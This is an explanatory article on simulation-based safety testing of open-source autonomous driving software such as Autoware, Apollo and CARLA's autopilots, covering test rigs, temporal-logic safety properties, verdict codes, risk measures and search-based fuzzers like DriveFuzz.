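# Scenario-based safety testing of open-source driving software: Autoware, CARLA's autopilot and similar systems

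## The driving software, the simulator and the test loop

Scenario-based testing checks driving software from the outside. A tester sets up a traffic situation, such as a car approaching a yield sign while another car comes along the main road, lets the software drive, and examines the recording for collisions and broken traffic rules. Most of this work happens in simulators because the situations are dangerous to stage on a real road and hard to repeat exactly. The software under test, the *autopilot*, decides how a car steers, brakes and accelerates. The car it drives is the *ego vehicle*.

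Researchers often test open-source autopilots. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four: Autoware, Apollo, and the autopilots that come with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. They argue that testing is the only way left to validate such software, because a mathematical proof of safety would need a model of the program and its surroundings. Both are too complex to model, they argue, and parts of the program are neural networks that engineers treat as opaque. They acknowledge that no number of experiments can rule out a violation, though an experiment can expose one.

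### Four autopilots, two of them made for real cars

Shinpei Kato, then an associate professor at Nagoya University, released Autoware in 2015 as a platform for other researchers. He now heads TIER IV, the Tokyo company that leads Autoware's development. TIER IV gave all rights in the software to the Autoware Foundation, an industry body founded in December 2018, according to 日本時事新聞's *自動運転ソフト「Autoware 2.0」公開 AI方式に対応、ティアフォーが開発主導* (2026), a Japanese news report on the latest version. Autoware runs on Linux and on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, a messaging layer through which separate programs on one robot exchange data.

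Autoware's perception component turns camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data into a list of objects, and its localization component places the car on a detailed map. The planning component then chooses a path and a speed, and the control component converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. The code has a stable layer, Autoware Core, and a layer of added and experimental functions, Autoware Universe.

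Several programs have been called Autoware, so a finding about "Autoware" applies to one version of one of them. Autoware.AI ran on ROS 1, and the Autoware Foundation's *Autoware.Auto* page describes its successor as a redesign for ROS 2 with more emphasis on reproducible behaviour. Version numbers are a poor guide to age. Li and colleagues used Universe 1.0, and two years later *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) used Universe 0.48.0.

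The Autoware Foundation announced Autoware 2.0 on 2 November 2026. Its new design has "generators", which propose paths for the car, and a "selector", which checks the proposals and picks one. But according to the Foundation's *Detailed architectural interface* page, version 2.0.0 runs only one generator at a time, either the hand-written planner or a neural network named Diffusion Planner, and does not yet launch the selector. The hand-written planner remains the default, so older tests of Autoware at least involve the same kind of planner that a new user gets today.

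According to the Autoware Foundation, Autoware is used on roads in 30 types of vehicle, in 20 countries and by 500 companies. Many of the recent announcements involve buses. TIER IV (2026) is working with the Technical University of Munich on a full-size city bus, and S&P Global's *Tier IV is enhancing its open-source Autoware with Nvidia's AI models* (2026) describes another bus project with Isuzu and Nvidia. 日本時事新聞 found that TIER IV's announcement gave no date and named no carmaker for commercial products built on 2.0.

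Apollo, from the Chinese internet company Baidu, has a similar chain of dozens of modules but uses its own messaging layer, Cyber RT, instead of ROS 2. According to Gasinski, Osikowicz and colleagues in *CAWSR*, researchers developing ways to generate scenarios mostly ran Apollo in the LGSVL simulator for years. Official support for LGSVL ended in January 2022. LGSVL also includes a simple autopilot, so the name can mean either the simulator or the driving program inside it.

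The same ambiguity is worse in CARLA. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the simulator as an open-source program built on the Unreal game engine, with three-dimensional towns, changeable weather, virtual sensors and a programming interface for scripting traffic. CARLA offers two ways to drive a car without outside software. The Traffic Manager drives the background cars that a user has switched to autopilot mode. The Behavior Agent is a Python program that drives a single car along a route in a cautious, normal or aggressive style. Studies test one or the other under similar names. Li and colleagues say the "Carla autopilot" draws some of its parameters at random, which fits the Traffic Manager.

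Both of CARLA's programs read the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, and neither has to drive a physical vehicle. Their failures are useful for checking a test method, but they are weak evidence about the safety of any car on the road. Autoware and Apollo, by contrast, are programs for real vehicles.

All four autopilots are built from separate parts. The alternative is *end-to-end* driving, which the Autoware Foundation's *Architecture roadmap* defines as a single neural network turning sensor data into a path for the car. The Foundation is moving that way, and on 11 November 2026 it announced an open end-to-end model, AutoE2E. Its *Autonomous driving stack architecture* page says the hand-coded modules of the traditional design perform robustly in known situations. It lists their weak points as unfamiliar scenes and manoeuvres that drivers negotiate with each other, such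 as merging and giving way. Li and colleagues chose to test these two manoeuvres.

In a modular stack, a tester can bypass perception and feed a ready-made list of objects to the planner. A network that goes directly from images to a path has no interface between perception and planning, so the tester has to supply images.

### Testing from outside

A *black-box* test uses only a program's inputs and outputs. The tester picks the starting positions, speeds and routes and watches how the car moves, without needing to read the code. CARLA's public benchmark, the Leaderboard, typically tests its entrants this way, as machine-learned drivers that expose only sensor inputs and control outputs.

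Researchers use open-source software for mostly practical reasons, even when their testing method doesn't need access to the code. Robotaxi companies do not give outsiders their software, but anyone can install Autoware, run it thousands of times and publish the version number so that others can repeat the experiment. When a run fails, researchers can also search the code for the cause. Gasinski and colleagues add that the end of LGSVL left many groups without an "industry-grade" program to test their methods on, so they built a tool for running Autoware in CARLA.

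In practice, black-box testing usually relies on some knowledge of the software's internals. Li and colleagues needed to know how well each car brakes and accelerates to set it a fair test. For Apollo, Autoware and LGSVL, they calculated this from the acceleration and braking rates defined in the software. They measured it from outside only for CARLA, by placing an obstacle ahead of a moving car and increasing the distance until the car stopped in time.

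### One turn of the loop

A test rig has three parts. A *test generator* produces the starting situation, a simulator plays it out, and an *oracle* checks the recording against written safety properties.

One of the situations from Li and colleagues is a crossing with a yield sign. The main road has a speed limit of 80 km/h, and the *critical zone*, where the two paths meet, covers 24 metres of the ego vehicle's route. When Apollo drives the ego vehicle, the generator starts it at 10 metres per second, 17.3 metres before the zone, which is the distance Apollo needs to stop from that speed. The generator also puts an *arriving vehicle*, which has priority, on the main road and a *front vehicle* beyond the crossing. These positions, speeds and routes make up the *test case*.

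The simulator then works in short cycles. At the start of each cycle, it sends each autopilot its car's position and speed, the obstacles ahead, any car arriving at the junction, and the signs and lights within visible range. Each autopilot computes its response for a fixed slice of simulated time, and the simulator updates every car on the map. A collision stops the run. Afterwards, the oracle goes through the recorded states one tick at a time, checking for instance whether two cars were ever in the critical zone together, and returns a verdict.

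In many studies, a script moves the surrounding cars, which are called *NPC vehicles* (from "non-player characters" in gaming). Li and colleagues' set-up can attach an autopilot to several cars at once, so an approaching vehicle may brake as a driver would. They note that most simulators allow only one car to have an autopilot.

The test loop should give the same result each time, but by default it does not. Autoware's modules run without a strict common clock, so the planner may finish before or after the controller needs its output, and the same starting state can lead to different drives. Li and colleagues rewrote Autoware's scheduling to run in lockstep, switched off multithreading in Apollo and fixed the random settings of the other two autopilots. These changes made runs repeatable but somewhat reduced coverage, because Autoware in lockstep shows one of the behaviours it can produce,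 and a car on the road may show another. Gasinski and colleagues' tool also runs everything in step, but they still warn of small variations between runs.

### Connecting Autoware to a simulator

Most simulators have their own programming interfaces and do not use ROS 2 messages, so a *bridge* has to connect them to Autoware. *BA-TRACE* (2026) describes how the bridge converts the simulator's data into ROS 2 messages and carries Autoware's control commands back.

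Maps also need converting, because CARLA reads the OpenDRIVE format, Autoware reads Lanelet2, and Apollo and LGSVL each have their own format. The maps supplied with CARLA did not cover all four formats, so Li and colleagues drew a new set. They also wrote their own bridge to CARLA 0.9.15. Other groups have used other bridges. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) ran Autoware through two of them, each with a different CARLA version. For one of these, the connection was stable only if CARLA started first, then the bridge, then Autoware.

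The bridge matters when interpreting the results, because a delay or a mistranslated command in it would look like bad driving by Autoware. This problem may lessen, since CARLA (2025) added built-in ROS 2 support in version 0.9.16, and TIER IV (2026) announced native Autoware support in CARLA 1.0 in November 2026. The studies that used version 0.9.15 or older had neither.

AWSIM, an open-source simulator built on the Unity game engine, avoids the translation because it communicates in ROS 2 and uses Lanelet2 maps, as Autoware does. A companion program, Scenario Simulator v2, reads a scenario file, moves the other traffic and advances the simulation. In Ito and Azumi's version of this set-up, the scenario gives the ego vehicle only a starting point and a destination, and Autoware drives it between them. The main drawback is that testing is slow. Choosing a scene took under a tenth of a second,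 even with 16 other cars, but nearly all the remaining time went on running and restarting AWSIM and Autoware.

### Camera images or true positions

The studies differ in what data they give the driving software, which determines what each test covers. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the bridge reads the state of the world from CARLA's programming interface and gives the software the true position of every relevant car, but no camera or lidar data. The tests therefore don't cover perception. Failures are more informative as a result, because a misread image can't have caused them. A pass is weaker evidence, since the same planner would have to work from imperfect data on a real road.

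Other test setups also simulate the sensors. The tool from Gasinski and colleagues sends Autoware simulated sensor data at every step. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which one machine runs CARLA to produce lidar and camera data and another runs Autoware to drive the car.

Ito and Azumi tested Autoware in simulation at junctions where buildings hide the crossing traffic. It collided in 78% of runs when it used only its own sensors, and in 40% when they also gave it some of the simulator's true positions of other road users, as roadside sensors might. The supplied data had no delays, losses or errors, and such data should help most at hidden junctions, so the gap would probably be narrower on an open road. It is still large enough that collision rates from tests with true positions should not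 be compared directly with rates from tests with sensors.

### From a sentence to a runnable test

Testers describe scenarios at four levels of detail. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, trace the scheme to the PEGASUS project. Here is an invented cut-in at each level:

| Level | What the description contains | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
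| Functional | Ordinary language | On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves in just ahead of the ego vehicle. |
| Abstract | Formal conditions on the cars | At the start, car B is one lane to the left and ahead. At the end, it is in the ego vehicle's lane, ahead and slower. |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Ego vehicle 20–30 m/s; car B 15–25 m/s; gap at the lane change 5–40 m |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Ego vehicle 25 m/s; car B 20 m/s; gap 12 m |

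Only the concrete version can run. In it the cars close at 5 metres per second, so if neither changed speed they would collide 2.4 seconds after the lane change. A logical scenario contains infinitely many such test cases, some trivial and some with an unavoidable crash, and choosing among them is the hard part of the method. Authors use the word "scenario" differently. For Li and colleagues it means the sequence of traffic states that a run produces, while in the description languages it means the text written beforehand.

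The industry's standard scenario language is OpenSCENARIO, from the standards association ASAM, and it has two forms. The XML form (the 1.x series) specifies a concrete scenario event by event, and Scenario Simulator v2 reads version 1.2 of it. The newer form, OpenSCENARIO DSL, describes what should happen but not how, so a tool has to find movements that fit the description. Bartocci and colleagues knew of no open-source tool that did this before theirs, which uses a logic solver to find a plan and a motion planner to turn it into trajectories.

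Scenic is a research language, based on Python, for describing a probability distribution over scenes and sampling from it. A user can require a car to be inside the junction, and Scenic then discards every sample that breaks the rule. The user can also require the car to be within 15 metres with a probability of at least 0.8. Ito and Azumi chose Scenic for this flexibility, although they first had to write a converter because it read only OpenDRIVE maps. Bartocci and colleagues are less enthusiastic, and class it with the XML form as a language in which the user must still specify how each scenario unfolds.

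Whether a scenario is a fair test depends on the software's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions (such as road types, speeds and weather) in which its designers intend it to work, rather than on which of these languages the scenario is written in. The domain can be very narrow. John reports in *Autoware.Auto V1.0.0 Release* that the first full release of Autoware.Auto supported valet parking. Autoware 2.0 includes a scheme for specifying these conditions for each kind of vehicle, with separate families for low-speed shuttles, motorway driver assistance and city robotaxis. The cut-in at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) is a reasonable test of the motorway system, but if a campus shuttle failed it, the fault would lie with whoever used the shuttle outside its domain.

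## Safety properties and how a run is judged

Whether a run passes or fails depends on which properties the tester chose to check against its log, so a failure rate means little unless the reader knows what those properties were.

### From a traffic rule to a check on a log

A human driver can obey "don't block the junction" without knowing exactly where the junction begins. A program needs a boundary. Li and colleagues use the 24-metre critical zone and state four properties in terms of it:

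| Property | Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | No two vehicles are in the critical zone at once. | All crossings |
| p2 | The ego vehicle does not stop inside the zone. | All crossings |
| p3 | The ego vehicle does not enter the zone on red. | Crossings with traffic lights |
| p4 | The ego vehicle is not inside the zone while a side light is green. | Crossings with traffic lights |

To check the four properties, the oracle needs only the list of cars in the zone, the ego vehicle's speed and the colour of the lights. A run can break any of the properties without a collision. Under p1, for instance, two cars in the zone at the same time count as a potential accident even if they miss each other by several metres. A car that creeps through the zone at walking pace does not break p2, because it never stops.

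Engineers often write such properties in *linear temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Two operators are enough here. G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every tick, and X ("next") means that it holds at the following tick. In this notation, p4 is:

G ¬(inside ∧ side_green)

In words: at every tick, it is not the case that the ego vehicle is inside the zone and a side light is green. Property p3 takes a little more work because it forbids entering on red, not being inside on red. A car that entered legally may still be in the zone when its light changes. An entry shows up in the log as a pair of ticks, with the car outside at one and inside at the next:

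G ((¬inside ∧ X inside) → X ¬red)

The invented log below illustrates both formulas. The ego vehicle's light turns yellow at second 0. As in Li and colleagues' tests, it stays yellow for 3 seconds, and then all lights are red for 2 seconds before the side road's light turns green. The ego vehicle starts 7 metres before the zone and drives at a steady 5 metres per second. To keep the table short, the clock ticks once a second and the car has no length.

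| Second | Metres past the zone's entrance | Ego vehicle's light | Side light | Inside? | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | Yellow | Red | No | Holds | Holds |
| 1 | −2 | Yellow | Red | No | Holds: entry comes next, on yellow | Holds |
| 2 | 3 | Yellow | Red | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| 3 | 8 | Red | Red | Yes | Holds: already inside | Holds |
| 4 | 13 | Red | Red | Yes | Holds | Holds |
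| 5 | 18 | Red | Green | Yes | Holds | **Fails** |
| 6 | 23 | Red | Green | Yes | Holds | **Fails** |
| 7 | 28 | Red | Green | No | Holds | Holds |

For p3, only the step from second 1 to second 2 matters, since that is the only entry. The light is yellow at second 2, so p3 holds for the whole run. For p4, the oracle checks each row separately. Up to second 4 the side light is red, so the part in brackets is false and the formula holds. At second 5 the car still has 6 metres to go and the side light is green, so p4 fails for the whole run, whatever the car does later.

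This car could have stayed safe either by accelerating at 0.5 m/s² to clear the zone in time or by braking at 1.8 m/s² to stop before it. Autoware made the same mistake in some of Li and colleagues' tests. When it started at 5 m/s, it broke p4 in every run in which the front vehicle was 45 metres or less beyond the crossing.

Real logs need more than one entry per second. A car at 80 km/h covers 22 metres in a second, so it could pass through most of a junction between two entries without the oracle detecting it.

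### The verdict codes

Li and colleagues' oracle also records which of two choices the ego vehicle made. At a merge or a yield sign, *progress* means that it reached the critical zone before the arriving vehicle. At traffic lights, it means that the car accelerated to cross. Holding back is *caution*. Together with the properties, this gives eight kinds of verdict:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CS | Safe caution: the ego vehicle held back and broke no property. |
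| PS | Safe progress: it went first and broke no property. |
| CU with a property, such as CUp1 | Unsafe caution: it held back but broke the named property. |
| PU with a property, such as PUp4 | Unsafe progress: it went first and broke the named property. |
| Ae | Accident in which the ego vehicle hits the arriving vehicle |
| Aa | Accident in which the arriving vehicle hits the ego vehicle |
| Blk | The ego vehicle gets stuck partway and blocks the arriving vehicle. |
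| Fsw | The autopilot's software fails. |

The car in the invented log would get PUp4 if the oracle counted its steady speed as progress.

Unsafe caution was common. At yield signs, LGSVL's autopilot gave way to the arriving vehicle by driving into the critical zone and waiting there, which is coded CUp1. Autoware often did the same, and when it came to a full stop the code was CUp1p2. Autoware also produced the opposite case, PUp1, in which it passed the point where the two paths cross before the other car did, but was still in the zone when that car entered.

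The summary table in Li and colleagues' paper probably contains a misprint. It gives CUp1p2 for LGSVL's 40 runs at traffic lights, but the detailed results give CUp2p4, meaning that the car stopped in the zone and was still there when the side light turned green. The written analysis matches the detailed results, and p1 makes little sense in a test where, as the paper says, arriving vehicles are irrelevant.

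None of the four properties applies to merges and lane changes, so the oracle can report only accidents, blockages and software failures there. If the ego vehicle pulls out so late that the arriving car has to brake hard, but the two do not touch, the verdict is PS. This partly explains why crossings with yield signs had the highest defect rate in the study, since a car has more ways to fail there.

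### Who is at fault in a collision

When two cars collide, Li and colleagues' oracle counts the car whose front end struck the other as at fault. This rule is easy to automate because it depends only on where the cars touched. Under it, the ego vehicle is at fault in Ae and the arriving vehicle is at fault in Aa.

Yet the paper counts both as defects of the autopilot under test. Of the 781 accidents in the merging tests, 593 were Aa. Excluding those would reduce Autoware's total from 176 accidents to 12.

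The details of Autoware's crashes support counting them against it. In some of the merges that began at 10 metres per second, it stopped at the merging point, and the arriving vehicle had too little room to brake and hit its side. In others, it slowed down while joining the main road and was hit from behind. Under the front-end rule, the arriving vehicle is at fault in both cases, but Autoware had a yield sign and pulled out anyway. It could always have waited, because the ego vehicle in the merging and yield-sign tests starts at its own stopping distance from the critical zone.

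When the same autopilot drives both cars in a crash at a junction, clearing the ego vehicle if the arriving vehicle braked too late only moves the blame to a second copy of the same program. The verdict does not show whether the error was in pulling out or in braking, so someone has to examine the run to find out.

This second argument fails if a script moves the arriving vehicle, because then the script may have caused the crash.

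### Generating the checker from the formula

With four properties, a programmer can write the oracle by hand. With longer lists, or properties about the order of events, it is safer to generate the checking program, called a *monitor*, directly from the formula. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta do this in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*. They adapted VIVAS, which began as a project for the European Space Agency, to CARLA and tested four machine-learned drivers from CARLA's Leaderboard on a three-lane motorway with two other cars. The drivers were limited to 5 metres per second, which is very slow for a motorway.

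Their monitor checks two things about each run: whether the property held, and whether the situation that the tester wanted actually occurred. This gives four outcomes:

| | Property held | Property broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended scenario occurred** | A relevant pass | A relevant failure |
| **Intended scenario did not occur** | Good driving in an unplanned situation | A failure in an unplanned situation |

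The second check prevents a run from passing when the planned scenario never happened. For example, a test may call for another car to cut in, but the car never does, perhaps because the ego vehicle was further back than expected. Since there is no collision, an oracle that checks only for collisions would record a pass. Goyal and colleagues leave such runs out of their coverage figures but still report them, since they may point to a flaw in the model that generated the test.

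Bartocci and colleagues' tool, RoadLogic, has a monitor for the second check only. The tool translates a scenario description into an automaton, a diagram of stages connected by conditions. In their overtaking example, one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane. It must move into the lane to the left, pass the other car, and return to the first lane 5 to 10 metres ahead of it. The recorded run must meet these conditions in order. The tool also checks that every car reached its goals in time. If a run doesn't conform, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

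All 70 runs in RoadLogic's basic experiment, ten for each of seven scenario descriptions, conformed to their descriptions. When the researchers drew distances and other parameters at random to get more variety, some runs did not conform and others timed out. These figures measure how well RoadLogic produces the scenario a tester asked for, not how safely the cars drove. The cars ran a research motion planner called FrenetiX, not Autoware.

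Rejecting runs can also hide failures if a tester uses the same procedure to judge an autopilot. The description covers the ego vehicle's movements as well as everyone else's, so a run may fail to conform because the ego vehicle drove badly. Discarding that run would remove the failure from the record, but Goyal and colleagues' fourth outcome keeps it.

A monitor can also check one component instead of the whole car. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, did this for Autoware's controller. The real controller is too complicated for a direct proof, so Ishii used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove that a simplified one reaches its target point within a set margin if its speed, acceleration and the curve it follows meet certain conditions. A monitor then checked whether logs from the real controller met those conditions.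 The logs came from simulation on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, where the car reached its targets to within roughly 0.2–0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

This is stronger evidence than a list of passed tests because it connects recorded behaviour to a proof, but it covers only the controller. If the planner produces a path through a red light, a controller that follows that path accurately will take the car through the light.

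### Risk measures

Many studies use a number that expresses how dangerous a run looked, instead of or alongside a verdict on what happened. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, list several of these *surrogate measures*. Three are common:

- **Time to collision** is the time left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For a car behind a slower one, it is the gap divided by the closing speed.
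- **Required deceleration** is the braking needed to avoid the crash. If the car in front keeps a steady speed, it is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap.
- **Post-encroachment time** is the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it.

Suppose an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s is 15 metres behind a car travelling at a steady 10 m/s. The time to collision is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 seconds, and the required deceleration is 10² ÷ (2 × 15) = 3.3 m/s². If the autopilot immediately brakes at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 10 metres before the speeds match, leaving the cars 5 metres apart. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 16.7 metres, so it hits the car in front. Both measures have the same initial values in the two runs, so a tester who treats any time to collision under 2 seconds as a failure would fail both, although only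 one ends in a crash.

The three measures can also miss a violation. In the invented log at the traffic lights, none of them applied because there was no other car, but the ego vehicle still broke p4.

Post-encroachment time is closely related to p1. If a tester measures it for the whole critical zone instead of a single point, p1 holds whenever the time is positive. A car that clears the zone 0.2 seconds before the next one enters gets the same PS as one that clears it 10 seconds before. The verdict doesn't record this difference, which a tester would want when looking for a harder test. Risk measures are useful for guiding a search, but Li and colleagues (2025) object to treating them as findings, because an inferred risk is not an observed violation.

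### Passing by standing still, or by luck

If an oracle checks only safety properties, a car that never moves gets a perfect score, because it never runs a red light or drives into anyone. Something close to this happened in Li and colleagues' 2024 tests. Autoware had no defects in 381 lane-change tests because it held back in every one, including those where the nearest cars in the other lane were 320 metres away. Li and colleagues describe this as over-cautious, but the verdict was still CS.

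A tester therefore needs some measure of performance too. The 2025 paper counts a run as successful if every state satisfies the properties and the last state is one of a set of target states, such as being beyond the junction. In temporal logic, the second condition uses the operator F ("eventually") and needs a deadline, such as leaving the junction within 20 seconds. Without a deadline, no log could show a failure, since the car might have moved off just after the recording stopped. Other studies measure the time to complete a route, or compare the drive with the best one theoretically possible.

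A car can also pass because nothing tested it. Li and colleagues give the example of a merge in which the ego vehicle ignores the arriving vehicle and keeps a constant speed. Let the ego vehicle be x_e metres from the merging point at speed v_e, and the arriving vehicle x_a metres away at speed v_a. Two cars within d metres of that point at the same time count as a collision. The careless car crashes only if

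|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a

The left side is the difference between the cars' arrival times, and the right side is the sum of half the time each car spends near the merging point. At equal speeds, the condition becomes |x_e − x_a| ≤ 2d. With d at 5 metres, the careless car passes whenever the starting distances differ by more than 10 metres, as they usually will if a tester picks them at random.

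The paper proposes using only tests that the ego vehicle would fail if it kept its speed. A pass then at least shows that the car reacted to something. The paper uses the same argument to question safety figures based on incidents per distance, because a car can follow another along a motorway for hours without meeting a conflict.

### Rules that are hard to check

Most test methods that check traffic rules check only simple ones, such as stopping at red lights and stop signs. According to Li and colleagues, the main obstacle to checking more complex rules is missing information. To check who has priority at a junction, an oracle needs data on which road is the main one, which entrance each sign controls and whether the two cars' routes cross. The programming interfaces of CARLA and LGSVL often don't supply this, so the tester has to add it. The 2024 tests avoided much of the problem by using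 purpose-made maps. At the yield-sign crossing, the ego vehicle always faced the sign and the arriving vehicle always had priority.

None of the four properties is a priority rule. p1 forbids the two cars to share the zone but does not require either to give way, so an ego vehicle that darts across and forces the arriving vehicle to brake still satisfies it. Human drivers are usually required not to make traffic on the main road slow down or swerve. To check that, an oracle has to compare what the arriving vehicle did with what it would have done without the ego vehicle, and the log records only what it did. A tester could repeat the test without the ego vehicle and compare the arriving vehicle's speed in the two logs, but this works only if the autopilots behave the same way each time.

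Priority can also change during a run. If the ego vehicle cuts in front of a car on the main road, that car loses its priority and becomes a following vehicle that has to keep its distance. At a junction where every entrance has a stop sign, as is common in the United States, priority depends on which vehicle arrived first, so the oracle has to check earlier entries in the log. Temporal logic can express such rules, but someone still has to define "arrived" and "cut in" in metres and seconds, and the chosen thresholds may determine whether a borderline run passes or fails.

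## Searching for failures and deciding who caused them

Random starting positions mostly produce uneventful drives. *Search-based testing* uses the result of each run to choose the next one, so the tests gradually get closer to a crash. Researchers have recorded hundreds of crashes this way, but when other researchers reviewed the crashes found by some search-based tools, they attributed many to the scripted traffic.

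### How a search works

Many search tools use a *genetic algorithm*, which borrows its vocabulary from evolution:

1. Write each test case as a list of numbers, such as an NPC vehicle's speed in each second.
2. Run a first batch of random test cases in the simulator.
3. Score each run by how close it came to a violation.
4. Make new test cases from the most dangerous ones, by combining two of them (*crossover*) and by changing some of the numbers at random (*mutation*).
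5. Run the new batch, and repeat until the time runs out.

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for scenarios in which Apollo collides. Each NPC vehicle has a list of speeds and a list of actions, with one entry for every second. The possible actions are driving straight, changing to the left lane and changing to the right lane.

In the invented example below, the ego vehicle drives steadily towards a crossing and reaches it after 4 seconds. An NPC vehicle starts on the side road, 40 metres from the crossing. The test case sets only this vehicle's speed, with one value for each of the first four seconds, and the vehicle keeps the last speed after that. The score is the difference between the two arrival times, and a difference of 0.3 seconds or less counts as a collision. To keep the arithmetic simple, the autopilot never reacts to the NPC vehicle.

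| Test case | NPC vehicle's speeds (m/s) | NPC vehicle arrives after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.0 s | 1.0 s |
| B | 12, 12, 16, 16 | 3.0 s | 1.0 s |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 8.0 s | 4.0 s |
| D | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| E: crossover of A and B | 8, 8, 16, 16 | 3.5 s | 0.5 s |
| F: mutation of E | 8, 8, 12, 16 | 3.75 s | 0.25 s, a collision |

The search keeps A and B, which came closest, and drops C and D. Test case E takes its first two speeds from A and its last two from B. The NPC vehicle then covers 16 metres in the first two seconds and the remaining 24 metres in 1.5 seconds, which halves the difference. A random mutation changes the third speed from 16 to 12, and the cars collide.

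A real autopilot reacts to the other car, so the tester has to run each test case to get its score. Chen and colleagues also choose the parents at random, weighted by score, so a less promising test case occasionally survives.

Combining two near misses through crossover does not always produce a more dangerous scenario, and Li and colleagues (2025) call crossover a heuristic that does not guarantee the most dangerous test case. The algorithm also has no built-in check for realism. Test case E requires the NPC vehicle to accelerate from 8 to 16 m/s in one second, which few cars can do, and only a limit set by the tester would exclude it.

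### DriveFuzz

Many authors call these tools *fuzzers*, after a technique in which testers feed a program many altered inputs until it fails. AV-Fuzzer (2020), an early fuzzer for driving software, varies the speeds and manoeuvres of two NPC vehicles that always start in the same places, and favours runs in which they get close to the ego vehicle.

In *DriveFuzz*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched a much wider range of situations. They tested Autoware and CARLA's Behavior Agent with simulated sensors so that a failure could come from any part of the software.

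A DriveFuzz search starts with a map, a starting point and a destination. In each cycle, the tool adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a puddle (an invisible slippery patch, like black ice). It runs several versions with different positions, speeds or weather and keeps the one with the worst driving for the next cycle, without combining versions (crossover). The scene gets busier until the ego vehicle does something wrong or the search reaches its limit.

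Some of the added vehicles and pedestrians obey the traffic rules, some follow a list of lane changes, some head straight for their destination whatever is in the way, and some stand still. Kim and colleagues tried to exclude crashes that were not the ego vehicle's fault by starting everything at least a few metres apart and suggesting speed limits of 20 mph for vehicles and 6 mph for pedestrians.

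If a run ends without a violation, DriveFuzz calculates a driving-quality score:

score = −(a + b + t + o + u + c/m)

Here *a* and *b* count the recorded frames with hard acceleration and hard braking, defined as at least 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity. The next three terms count hard turns (*t*), *oversteer* (*o*), in which the car turns more than the driver steered, and *understeer* (*u*), in which it turns less. The smallest distance to any other road user is *m*, and *c* is an adjustable weight.

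Suppose a run has four frames of hard braking and one of hard turning, the ego vehicle passes 0.5 metres from a pedestrian, and *c* is 1. The score is −(4 + 1 + 2) = −7. A run with no hard braking or turning and a closest distance of 4 metres scores −0.25, so the search continues from the first run.

This score penalizes hard braking, which is often the right response. A scripted car that cuts in recklessly lowers the score just as bad driving by the software under test does, so the search can end up favouring scripts in which other cars drive recklessly.

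The oracle checks for collisions, speeding, leaving the lane, running a red light and standing still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. Kim and colleagues tested it by forcing each kind of violation 100 times. It missed four of the 500, all lane departures, because of a known fault in one of CARLA's sensors. They forced the collisions by having another vehicle drive into the back of the ego vehicle. The oracle reported these as intended, which means that it records a collision regardless of who caused it.

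In about a week of running, DriveFuzz found 33 new bugs:

| Program | New bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 17 | It mistakes the flat road at the bottom of a steep hill for an obstacle and stops for good. It detects a car cutting in, but the planner ignores it. It drives over the kerb on sharp right turns. |
| CARLA's Behavior Agent | 13 | It waits at stop signs for a green light that never comes. At junctions, it checks for obstacles only in its own lane. |
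| CARLA itself | 3 | It does not apply Autoware's steering commands properly. One map lists a blocked dead end as a usable lane. |

Eight of the 17 Autoware bugs were in planning, six in perception (including localization), two in control and one in combining sensor data. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed eight of the Autoware bugs and two of the simulator bugs. Autoware has changed a great deal since 2022, so the current version may not have all of these bugs.

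Kim and colleagues also measured whether the score helps. In six hours of testing Autoware from one starting scenario, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 violations with the score and 10 without. But all 19 came from the same three bugs, so using the score produced more violations per hour but did not necessarily expose more faults. In two of the three bugs, Autoware failed to move out of the way of a vehicle approaching from the side or behind.

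The DriveFuzz paper argues that AV-Fuzzer would have missed 26 of the 34 bugs DriveFuzz detected (33 new ones and one known Autoware problem). It bases this on AV-Fuzzer's source code, which allows only a small set of situations and checks only for collisions between vehicles. The argument is reasonable, but the two tools were not run side by side.

### Newer tools and real crash reports

After DriveFuzz, many more tools appeared, each with its own scenario format, simulator and driving software. Several depended on LGSVL and became hard to reuse when support for it ended. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) puts 12 driving systems and five search methods on one platform built around CARLA. A test case is a file that lists the cars, pedestrians, obstacles, weather and traffic-light timings, and any of the search methods can alter it. The format is called OpenScenario but is not the ASAM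 standard of almost the same name.

Drivora can run several simulators at once, and the number of completed tests rises almost in proportion to the number of simulators. This helps because DriveFuzz runs took about 150 seconds on average, 94% of which was simulation. So far, Cheng and colleagues have published only demonstrations and have not compared the 12 systems. In one demonstration, a driving system based on a vision-language model mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and did not move. In another, three cars running the same software blocked one another, which could not happen in a test with a single autopilot.

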